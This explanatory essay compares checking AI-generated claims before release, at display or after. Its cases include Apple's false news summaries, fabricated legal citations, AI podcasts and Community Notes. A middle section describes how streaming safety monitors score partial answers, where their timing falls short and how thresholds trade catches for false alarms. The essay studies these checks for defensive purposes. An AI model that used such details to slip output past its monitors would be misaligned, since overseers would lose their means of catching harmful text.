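# When to check AI-generated claims: before release, at display or after

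## What happens between an AI's claim and its correction

An AI-generated claim is a statement of fact or a judgement that an AI system produces and a person then reads, such as a chatbot's answer about tax, a one-line summary of the news, or a suggested diagnosis. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and automatic summaries, write such claims in seconds, and some are false. A person may need hours or days to find an error and tell those who read it, and sometimes nobody tells them. People therefore disagree about whether humans should check the output before anyone sees it, when a reader sees it, or after release.

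### Apple's news alerts

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in Britain on 11 December 2024 (Apple, 2024). One feature summarises several notifications from an app in a single alert on the lock screen. That week, some iPhone owners saw an alert under BBC News's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, but he had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The rest of the alert, on Syria and South Korea, was accurate, according to BBC News's *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly. All this had happened by 14 December, when the programmer Simon Willison (2024) linked to the BBC's report.

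On 21 November, before the BBC complained, a journalist at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, drew attention to a summary of New York Times alerts that turned an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into "Netanyahu arrested" (BBC News could not verify the screenshot). The errors continued after the BBC's complaint. On 3 January 2025, the date given in Silicon Republic's *Apple to update AI feature after BBC issues complaint* (2025), summaries of BBC alerts named Luke Littler as world darts champion hours too early and falsely said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

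Apple first answered the BBC on Monday 6 January, more than three weeks after the complaint. It promised an update to "further clarify" when a summary came from its AI. In BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, objected that such a label "just transfers the responsibility to users". His organisation had wanted the feature switched off since December, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Apple gave way on 16 January, about five weeks after the Mangione headline and eight after the Netanyahu one. Brome (2025), in *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News*, reported that day that a new test version of the iPhone software, iOS 18.3, disabled the summaries for every news and entertainment app. Other users had to wait for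 the finished update.

People who read the press coverage learned of the error, but none of the BBC's reports, including BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, mentions a correction sent to the phones that had displayed the false headline. According to TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Falsely Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself*, the alert went to "an unknown number of people", and Apple did not disclose how many users had reported a faulty summary. In the iOS 18.3 release notes, which MacTrast reproduced, Apple wrote that news summaries were "temporarily unavailable", in a line that did not name any headline or admit a mistake. Someone who saw only the alert in December could have gone on believing the story, and believing that it came from the BBC.

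Apple restored the feature for news apps in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, with a warning in red that AppleInsider quoted: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The finished version, released that autumn, added a footer, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", to each news summary. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, Ryan Christoffel recalled seeing no errors on his own phone since the return, compared with roughly one a week across all apps before the suspension. But AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's on-device model on 900 ambiguous social scenarios and found that its summaries contained an invented association 15% of the time. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, notification summaries are still available, and users choose which apps they apply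 to.

### The life of a claim

The phone itself generated the Mangione headline. Apple describes an on-device language model with about 3 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The Independent noted that different users see different summaries because each phone writes its own. No editor at Apple or the BBC could therefore have read the headline before it appeared, and there was no master copy to correct. Willison concluded that it is irresponsible to have a language model summarize headlines without human review. Apple would have had to abandon this design to have people review each summary.

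The stage after generation is first display, when a person sees the claim. In most chatbots these two stages almost coincide, because streaming shows the answer word by word while the model is still producing it. The next stage is spread or use, when the reader repeats the claim to a colleague, shares it, or acts on it. At some point someone may discover the error, as the BBC did, and someone may issue a correction. The last stage is what readers still believe afterwards, which depends on whether the correction reached them and what they did with it.

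An AI's claim can be checked before, at or after display. A person or a machine must finish a pre-release check before anyone sees or uses the output. Apple, for example, could have had software compare each summary with the original alerts and show the originals whenever the two disagreed. At display, the reader does the checking, perhaps with help from a label or a warning. An iPhone owner could tap the Mangione summary and read the BBC's own alerts underneath, as 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* explains, but only a reader who already doubted the summary had much reason to. Daring Fireball's *Apple Claims It Will Soon ‘Further Clarify’ Which Notifications Are AI-Generated Summaries* (2025) argues that few people knew what the small icon beside a summary meant, so even an owner who had knowingly turned on a "beta" feature could reasonably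 take the headline for the BBC's. After display, checking means finding the error and correcting it.

Two measures describe how well that last kind of check works. *Correction lag* is the time from a claim's first display to the first display of its correction. If a false post goes up at noon and a correction appears beneath it at six, the lag is six hours. *Correction reach* is the share of people exposed to the claim who also see the correction. If 200,000 people read the post and 30,000 of them read the correction, the reach is 15%. A short lag does not guarantee a wide reach. The BBC published the truth about the Mangione headline within days, so the lag was short, but nobody can calculate the reach because nobody has published how many people saw the alert or how many later read the BBC's article. Researchers have measured both quantities for posts on social media, where platforms keep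 the necessary records.

A retracted claim can keep shaping people's reasoning even after they have read the retraction, which is called the *continued influence effect*. For example, a diner might read that a restaurant poisoned its customers, then read that the story was false and accept this, but still book a table somewhere else. Psychologists have run many experiments on retracted claims, and the results bear on how much a fast correction helps.

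### How an answer pulls on the person who checks it

Checks before and at display also have a weakness, because the checker has usually read the AI's answer first. *Anchoring* is the influence of the first answer a person sees or gives on their final judgement. For example, an insurance assessor who would have valued water damage at £5,000 sees an AI estimate of £8,000 and settles on £7,000. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when a traveller follows an app to platform 4 while the station's departure board shows platform 9. People may do this because they overlook signs of an error or because they consider the system's judgement better than their own, according to research by the Open Data Institute, a British data-policy non-profit, reported in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

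Anchoring and automation bias are different faults, though they can occur together. Anchoring shifts a judgement by degrees and needs no special trust in machines, since a number from a colleague can have the same effect. Deferring to an AI counts as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence available, so an assessor who defers because they have no photographs of the damage may be making the best choice they can.

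Both can lower the *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a check detects. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are wrong and an editor stops 40 of them, the catch rate is 80%, and the other ten are published. The catch rate doesn't account for false alarms, so an editor who blocked all 1,000 summaries would have a catch rate of 100% despite publishing nothing.

Researchers who study advice put a number on its pull with a simple ratio, the weight of advice:

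weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone estimates that a town has 40 cafés, learns that an AI's estimate is 80, and revises their answer to 60. The weight they gave the AI's estimate is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. If they then learn that the AI's figure was a mistake but lower their answer only to 50, the weight is still (50 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.25. This lingering influence of a retracted claim is called the continued influence effect.

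The ratio measures the advice's influence, regardless of whether the advice is accurate. If the town really has 80 cafés, moving from 40 to 60 cuts the person's error from 40 to 20. If it has 45, the same move raises the error from 5 to 15. The weight is 0.5 in both cases. The ratio is also undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero.

It also needs an initial answer. A *two-step workflow* provides one by having the person record a provisional judgement before the AI's answer appears. In a *one-step workflow*, the person sees the AI's answer together with the case, so there is no earlier judgement, and researchers must compare the results with those of people who worked without the AI. The two-step workflow is one form of *delayed display*, in which the AI's answer is withheld until the person has formed a judgement or a set time has passed. The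 two-step workflow still allows anchoring, because people can cling to their own first answer as well as to the AI's.

### Public claims and private answers

The effect of a check's timing depends on who reads the claim. A public claim has many readers, who arrive over hours or days. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly labelled a Metropolitan Police video of a protest as fake, and the claim drew two million views, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. Every hour that such a claim goes uncorrected, more people read it without the correction, but a correction attached to the post still helps everyone who comes later. Because the claim is public, a stranger may also spot the mistake.

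A private answer has one reader, who may act on it within minutes. The consumer group Which? asked several chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are British tax-free savings accounts. The question deliberately overstated the allowance, which was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules, while Gemini, Meta's assistant and Perplexity pointed it out. In the same research, which Business Companion (2025) summarised, Copilot wrongly told users that a cancelled or delayed flight always entitles them to a full refund. A correction after two hours would be fast for a viral post, but it is too late for a saver who transferred the money within ten minutes. Other people may also be unable to spot the error, because different users can get entirely different answers to the same question, as The Decoder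 reported from BBC research on AI assistants. A journalist who repeats the question may never see the faulty answer.

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact's report on the potential harm of falsehoods already in circulation, does not show how often such private errors do harm, because its sample mixes chatbot statements with fabricated videos, images and audio.

 

Full Fact (2026), the British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbot answers changed after a correction was published. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about each claim to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing a fact check, then asked again afterwards. They counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Some answers improved after publication. Every model that had mistaken a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one now answered correctly.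 But two Gemini models kept describing a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine. Grok dropped a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but in the same answer denied that he was the mayor.

Google replied that the test used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. OpenAI also said that the set-up did not match the ordinary ChatGPT experience. These are fair reasons not to treat the 39 errors as a rate for ordinary users, but they don't solve the problem of timing. Someone who got a wrong answer on Monday has no particular reason to ask again on Thursday, so the correction reach for that person is zero even if the model now answers perfectly.

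Apple's alerts fall between the two types. Each phone generated a summary for its owner alone, as with a private answer, but many owners could receive much the same falsehood under a trusted news outlet's name. There was no shared post where anyone could attach a correction, and a new alert from the BBC correcting the error might have gone through the same summariser.

### Three views and four questions

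One view is that AI claims should be checked before release, at least where errors can do damage. Willison demands human review, and Reporters Without Borders said Apple should not restore news summaries until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Another view favours releasing claims at once and correcting them quickly. Daring Fireball comes close to this view, calling the summaries very useful and their mistakes rare. It asked for clearer labels and fewer errors but dismissed calls for removal as "hysterical nonsense". A third view is that people should judge for themselves before they see the AI's answer. This suits a doctor with a scan or an assessor with a file, but it is little help to someone glancing at a lock screen, who has no evidence of their own about the news.

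These views differ on several questions of fact. One is how far corrections travel compared with the original claim. If most readers of a false claim soon see its correction, releasing claims at once does little harm. Another is whether beliefs recover when the correction arrives. If they do not, harm remains even when every reader sees the correction, and the case for checking first is stronger. A third is whether reviewers catch errors in AI answers they have already read. A low catch rate would weaken any human check that starts from the AI's answer, including one before release, and would favour delayed display.

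Holding back a thousand answers to stop a few errors also delays all the correct ones, and not every error is worth the delay. Of the 112 AI-generated or AI-altered falsehoods that Full Fact analysed, 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm. Figures like these make *selective checking* attractive, where reviewers examine only some outputs, chosen by risk, by uncertainty or at random. This approach depends on someone being able to identify the dangerous outputs in time.

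## The case for checking before release

When a check stops an error before display, no reader sees it, so nobody has to trace readers or worry that they still believe it. Correction lag and correction reach matter only for the errors that the check misses.

The argument for checking before release is strongest when someone will act on a claim and cannot undo the act. A pharmacist cannot take back a wrong dose once the patient has swallowed it. Police can release a man whom face recognition misidentified, but he has already spent a night in a cell. A lawyer can withdraw a faulty court filing, but by then the judges have spent hours on it and the client may have lost the appeal. In all these cases, a trained person decides whether to act on the machine's output, and existing rules mostly make that person responsible for checking it.

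### What courts require of lawyers

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his appeal briefs and did not verify the results. The state's Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated, and that his reply brief contained many more fake citations (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025). He argued that he had not known AI could invent cases. The court rejected this argument on 12 September 2025, holding that lawyers have a fundamental duty to read the authorities they cite and make sure that those authorities support the point (excerpted in TDCAA, 2025).

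According to Mondaq's *California Court of Appeal Warns Against Attorney Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, the court said that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation, from AI or anywhere else, that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". It fined the lawyer $10,000 because the judges had wasted so much time looking for authorities that did not exist.

The best evidence in *Noland* for checking before release is that the opposing lawyers apparently didn't notice the fake citations until the court raised the matter. The court refused to award them their legal fees, even though it found the appeal frivolous. Lawsuits have a built-in check, because each side's lawyers have a strong motive to find the other's mistakes. One case cannot show how often opponents miss fake citations, but few AI-generated claims are read by anyone as motivated to find errors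 as an opposing lawyer.

Other courts require filers to certify in writing that they have done this checking. One federal judge's order, *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado), requires everyone who used AI in drafting to certify that a human reviewed the AI's language for accuracy, even if someone edited it later, and that every citation refers to a real case. The Eastern District of Texas required this kind of checking only of people who represented themselves until October 2025, when it extended the duty to all litigants after seeing that licensed lawyers were relying on AI too (JD Supra, *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*). Florida's new rule requires both lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme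 Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). Connecticut's judges applied their rule to evidence produced by AI as well as citations, and threatened to end the cases of people who ignore it (Law360, *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). In Pennsylvania, a committee that advises the state's Supreme Court was still considering a similar requirement in November 2026 (Altoona Mirror, 2026, *State may require court filers to verify AI citations*).

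Some of these duties take more work than others. A clerk with a legal database can confirm in a minute that a case exists. Checking a quotation means opening the judgment, and checking that the judgment supports the lawyer's argument means reading and understanding it. *Noland* requires all three checks. A lawyer who checked only that each case was real would satisfy the citation half of the Colorado certificate but could still mislead the court about what the cases decided.

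A certificate is also a weaker check than it looks. The judge cannot tell from a signature whether the lawyer read anything, so a false certificate comes to light only if someone finds a fake citation in the filing. The courts therefore rely on punishment after release to make people check before it. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, has gone furthest. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), a woman without a lawyer appealed against the dismissal of her job-discrimination claims. The judges upheld the dismissal and added that her misuse of generative AI was reason enough on its own to throw out the appeal.

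On 20 November 2026 the same court posted a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented parties to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that from the start of 2027 the court can respond to violations by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived, deciding the appeal against the offender or imposing a fine. Henderson also reports that Damien Charlotin, a French data consultant, found fewer court cases with invented citations worldwide in 2026 than the year before, which he credits to greater awareness of the problem and better models. The decline is encouraging, but it is unclear how much the certificates contributed, and the Tenth Circuit's rule had not yet taken effect.

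### News copy and face matches

The Associated Press, an American news agency, treats the output of generative AI tools as "unvetted source material". Its journalists must apply the same judgement and sourcing standards to a chatbot's answer as to a tip from a stranger. The agency published this policy in August 2023 and said then that staff did not use ChatGPT to create publishable content. Amanda Barrett of the agency told Poynter (2023), a journalism institute, that a reporter could ask for an AI summary of an article, but an editor had to treat it like any other copy.

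Barrett's *Updates to generative AI standards* describes some experiments the agency later allowed. For example, an AI model could translate English stories into Spanish, but a member of the Spanish translation staff would edit the copy as necessary before it went to customers. Every item had to begin with a journalist's work and be edited by a journalist before publication. This arrangement works because each story has only one Spanish text for an editor to read, whereas each of Apple's phones generated its own summary.

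Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a stricter check for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing a face on camera with a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match, such as by stopping someone at a door, until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The restriction applies to acting on the match, so the system may show it to the two checkers immediately.

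The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies requiring a second person by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. If each checker catches 80% of wrong matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and the catch rate rises to 96%. But both checkers are looking at the same two faces, which the system has already matched. If a strong resemblance fools the first checker, it will probably fool the second, and the true catch rate will lie somewhere between 80% and 96%. The requirement to check "separately" helps only if the second checker does not know what the first decided. The preamble also allows the system's operator to be one of the two.

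The requirement does not take effect until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same date for this class of systems. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the requirement (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). Even after it takes effect, the Act lets EU or national lawmakers drop the second checker in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the requirement disproportionate, so a government may exempt cases like the wrongful arrest, which is the obvious reason for the rule.

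### How software checks an answer

Companies can't have a lawyer or an editor review every chatbot reply, so they use software to check them. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A *full-output check* evaluates the complete answer before releasing it. A *streaming check* evaluates the partial answer after each new token and can stop the model midway.

Suppose a model writes 20 words a second and the answer runs to 300 words. With a full-output check that takes one second, the reader looks at an empty screen for 16 seconds. With a streaming check, the first word can appear almost at once. The price of that speed is easy to see with the tax-free savings accounts that caught out some chatbots in the test by Which?, where the yearly allowance was £20,000:

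| Words on the screen | What a monitor can conclude |
|---|---|
| You can pay £25,000 | Nothing yet, since the sentence may be about a pension |
| You can pay £25,000 into an ISA | Doubtful, but "over two tax years" would make it true |
| You can pay £25,000 into an ISA this tax year | False |

By the time the monitor can reliably detect the error, the saver has read all of it. If the monitor stops the model one step earlier, the saver has still seen "£25,000" next to "ISA", and the monitor will also cut off correct answers about two tax years. Software can erase the sentence from the screen, but the saver may remember it. A developer can reduce the problem by delaying the display by one sentence, so that each sentence appears only after the monitor has passed it. For a 20-word sentence at this speed, the extra wait is about a second.

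Researchers have built streaming monitors mainly to stop harmful text, such as instructions for a crime. Ordinary moderation software is trained on complete texts and performs poorly on fragments. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter detector on complete answers and then ran it on partial ones. It caught 98% of the harmful answers but also flagged 37% of the harmless ones.

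They therefore built FineHarm, a set of 29,000 prompts and responses with a label on every word. Labelling nearly nine million words by hand would have been very expensive, so they had a language model mark each sentence as harmful or harmless, then counted the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful words. They concede that this rule may miss finer shades of meaning.

Their monitor reads the prompt and the answer so far, and estimates from the newest token how likely the answer is to be harmful. During training it also learns to judge the complete answer, and a third part of the training discourages it from contradicting itself. If *r* is its score for the whole response and *t* is the highest score it gave to any single token, training pushes this quantity towards 1:

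consistency = 1 − r + r × t

Suppose the monitor rates the whole answer 0.9 but no token above 0.2. The consistency is then 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28, and training penalises the monitor heavily for flagging an answer without flagging any token in it. If one token scores 0.9, the consistency rises to 0.91. This teaches the monitor to link early words to how the answer will develop.

The monitor stops the model once it has counted *k* harmful tokens, and the operator chooses *k*. As Li and colleagues raised *k*, the share of flagged answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. A children's service would probably want a lower *k* than a shop's help desk.

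With *k* tuned for the best balance, the largest version scored 97.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms. A detector of the same size that read complete answers scored 92.8, but at a smaller size the full-answer detector scored slightly higher, 98.2 to 97.9. On average, the monitor needed to see only the first 18% of a harmful answer, and it caught more than 80% of harmful answers within the first 30% of their text. But 18% of a 300-word answer is about 54 words, which are already on the screen unless the developer has held them back.

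A monitor can act earlier if it predicts how an answer will continue. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a monitor developed at the company SB Intuitions that forecasts the harm a partial answer is likely to lead to. To create its training data, the researchers had four language models each write four continuations of every partial answer. Another model scored the 16 completed answers from 0 for safe to 1 for harmful, and the researchers trained StreamGuard to predict the average. If 12 answers scored 1 and four scored 0, the target was 0.75, even if the partial answer contained nothing objectionable yet. Once trained, StreamGuard estimates this number without writing any continuations. The monitors that the researchers timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, less than the models they were paired with needed to write another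 token.

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm began. The 8-billion-parameter version stepped in by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, stepped in later in 2.5%, and missed the harm in 4.9%. A model of the same size that looks for text that has already become harmful was on time in 89.9% of cases and missed 7.9%. False alarms were about equal, at 4.5% and 4.6% of harmless answers chosen to resemble harmful ones. Training StreamGuard on the worst of the 16 continuations rather than the average raised the on-time rate to 95.1%, but also raised false alarms to 6.8%. Even when StreamGuard is on time, a reader who watches each word arrive may already have seen a whole harmful sentence. If the developer shows the answer one sentence late, an on-time intervention can block that sentence before the reader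 sees it.

### When the target is a false claim

Neither team tested its monitor on factual errors, and the results there would probably be worse. In FineHarm, 12,677 of the 12,837 harmful answers responded to a harmful prompt, and the monitor reads the prompt. After a request for help with a crime, the first few words of the answer often show whether the model is refusing or complying, which probably explains some of the early detections. A question about savings accounts doesn't signal that the answer will be wrong, and a wrong answer can begin with the same words as a right one.

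Harm is also largely visible in the text, but nothing in the phrase "£25,000 into an ISA this tax year" shows that it is false. To check it, the monitor needs the current allowance, either from memory or from a source, and a lookup is unlikely to fit into the few milliseconds between tokens. A monitor that relies on memory may share the model's mistake. Two of the chatbots in the Which? test accepted the £25,000 figure, and a monitor built on either might well have approved it.

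Forecasting may carry over better than detection. Suppose a monitor could sample continuations of "You can pay" in reply to the saver's question, and half gave £20,000 and half £25,000. The split would show that the model was guessing, even if the monitor could not determine which figure was right, and the monitor could hold the answer back before any figure appeared. Sampling would not catch an error that the model makes every time, because all the continuations would agree.

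The right response to an alarm also depends on what triggered it. A monitor can stop instructions for a crime after 50 words without depriving the reader of anything worth having, but if it stops a useful 300-word answer over one wrong figure, the reader loses the rest. The software should instead correct the figure and continue. These differences favour checking factual claims in the full output, or at least checking each finished sentence against a trusted source. A simple program could have compared the quotations in the *Noland* brief with the published judgments and flagged the fabricated ones before the lawyer filed it. He would still have had to read the cases to judge whether the genuine quotations supported his argument.

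### Computer-checked proof

The strongest pre-release check exists in mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. A small core program, the kernel, does the checking by applying fixed rules of logic. To prove that the square of an even number is even, an AI might write the number as 2m and its square as 4m², which is 2 × 2m². If it writes 4m instead of 4m², the kernel rejects the step. A confident explanation has no effect on the result, so the check is not subject to anchoring or automation bias, and the kernel will reject an unreliable author's bad steps even if there are thousands of them.

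In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel checked every logical step. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* had reported a similar proof, for which the company's model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11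 days, including proofs of 30,300 theorems. No mathematician could read either proof in a reasonable time, but the kernel's check makes that unnecessary.

The work also tested the older method of having experts read a proof and decide whether it holds. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair, besides many small slips such as misprints and errors in tables. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Axiom's proof takes a different route. The gap had remained for nearly 40 years, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026).

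Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a Lean version of the same theorem, written years before anyone had a formal proof. It states that every finite simple group belongs to one of the listed kinds. To avoid proving everything beneath the statement, van Doorn added an axiom called "omitted", which lets Lean accept any proposition without a proof. That was a sensible and open choice for his purpose, but if someone left the same axiom in a supposed proof, Lean would accept even a false claim such as 1 = 2.

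A reader can rule out that trick quickly, because Lean lists the axioms on which a proof depends. A faulty definition is harder to spot. Suppose the definition of "simple group" contained a mistake that no group could satisfy. The theorem would then hold for every simple group, since there would be none, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. Mathematicians also have to confirm that the formal description of each listed group is correct, including the largest of the 26 exceptional groups, the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Even so, they only have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, instead of 43.1 million lines.

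Most AI-generated claims cannot be proved or disproved from a set of axioms. To check the headline that Luigi Mangione shot himself, for example, a checker has to start with what the BBC actually reported.

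## The case for releasing at once and correcting quickly

A proof checker's kernel can't settle most AI-generated claims. Checking these claims before release usually takes a person's time, and it delays true claims along with false ones.

People who would rather release claims at once and correct them quickly think checking before release isn't worth the delay. They can cite Full Fact's analysis, which suggests that most errors do little damage. Readers also know things that no reviewer knows. An editor might approve a photograph captioned with the wrong village, but someone who lives in the village pictured will notice. Language models can now write corrections too.

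### The Washington Post's podcasts

The Washington Post tried releasing first in December 2025, when it launched AI-generated podcasts in its mobile app. Listeners could choose topics and AI hosts (Tani, 2025, *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*). The Post already knew that the feature made mistakes. Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’* that testers had failed between 68% and 84% of the scripts in three rounds of trials. Staff described invented and misattributed quotations, and commentary that presented a source's opinion as the Post's own.

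The Washington Post's product team recommended releasing its AI podcast tool with a warning label and promised to "iterate through the remaining issues". A spokesperson defended the decision, saying, "This is how products get built and developed in the digital age." One editor wanted the tool pulled immediately, but the Post planned to continue, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*.

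The Post had told its testers to fail any script they were unsure about, which raised the failure rate. But even if half the failures were over-cautious, at least a third of the scripts were unfit to publish. The internal review also concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to help much, so the promise to iterate is hard to believe. Improving the product also helps only future listeners, not people who have already heard a fabricated quotation. Releasing at once is defensible only if corrections can reach the people who received the errors, which a "beta" label does not ensure.

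### How a Community Note gets published

X's Community Notes is a much better test of the idea, because it has a working method of correction. X, then called Twitter, started it as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems. A *Community Note* is a short, sourced correction that appears under a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The post stays up in the meantime. Human contributors can propose a note on any post, so the system covers public claims by a chatbot such as Grok, but not its private answers.

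At first only contributors can see a proposed note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The software then publishes the note, rejects it, or leaves it waiting under the label "Needs More Ratings". Its decision can change for two weeks and is then final. Someone who saw the post before the note appeared may never learn of the correction. *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that X was working in July 2026 on alerts for users who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later received a note.

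A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide which posts get notes. X's software instead estimates how much of a note's support comes from the raters' viewpoints, and discounts that part. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

The overall mean measures how generous ratings are across the whole system, and the rater intercept measures how generous this rater is compared with others. The rater factor is the rater's position on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. In practice, the scale runs roughly from the political left to the political right. The note factor measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The note intercept measures the appeal that remains after accounting for raters' viewpoints.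 X publishes a note if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions.

Suppose the overall mean and the rater intercept add up to 0.2 for everyone, and each rater has a factor of either 0.8 or −0.8. Eighty people on one side rate a note helpful, and 20 on the other side rate it not helpful. A note intercept of 0.3 and a note factor of 0.625 fit these ratings exactly:

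0.2 + 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1

0.2 + 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.625 = 0

The note fails on both its intercept and its factor, despite an average rating of 0.8. Suppose that four in five people on each side find another note helpful and the rest do not. Its average is also 0.8, but its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.6, so X will publish it if enough people rate it.

### Why a well-rated note has to wait

The software pulls every note's score towards zero, so that a few enthusiastic ratings cannot publish it. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as giving each new note about nine imaginary ratings that show no support:

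note intercept = average leftover × k / (k + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, and the leftover is what remains of a rating after subtracting the other terms in the formula. For the note that both sides liked, the average leftover is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After ten ratings its intercept is only 0.6 × 10 / 18.97 = 0.32, so it has to wait. If later raters like it just as much, it reaches 0.40 at the eighteenth rating. Notes with slightly weaker support wait much longer:

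| Average leftover | Intercept after 10 ratings | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 0.26 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 0.24 | 72 |

A "somewhat helpful" rating can even push a note back below the threshold. If the nineteenth rater gives one, the leftover from that rating is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the intercept falls from just over 0.40 to 0.397. Laprevotte treats this as a fault because the rater supported the note, but the drop is not very surprising, since adding a below-average value lowers any average.

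The penalty protects against chance and against small groups of accounts that rate together. But it works well only if more ratings arrive, and often they don't. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that met every core condition except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have reached it if further ratings had resembled the ones they already had. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from established raters after the first day, and 69% received none after the third day.

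### What AI writers changed

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, June 2025) proposed that people and language models should both write notes but only people should rate them, because trust in the system comes "not from who drafts the notes, but from who evaluates them". Several of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X, which admitted the first AI writer to the program in September 2025. Keith Coleman, a co-author and a vice-president of product at X, later told the news site Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers".

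*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that X was publishing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started. In June 2026, one AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the published notes. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

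Miller and colleagues run Community Notes and built the Community Writer, so they are assessing their own work. But they have released its code, and X publishes the notes and ratings, so outsiders can check many of the figures. The 86% needs more caution because it compares two dates, and some of the growth between them may be due to a second scoring model rather than to AI writers. Laprevotte points out that X introduced this model, which can publish notes with fewer ratings, in November 2025.

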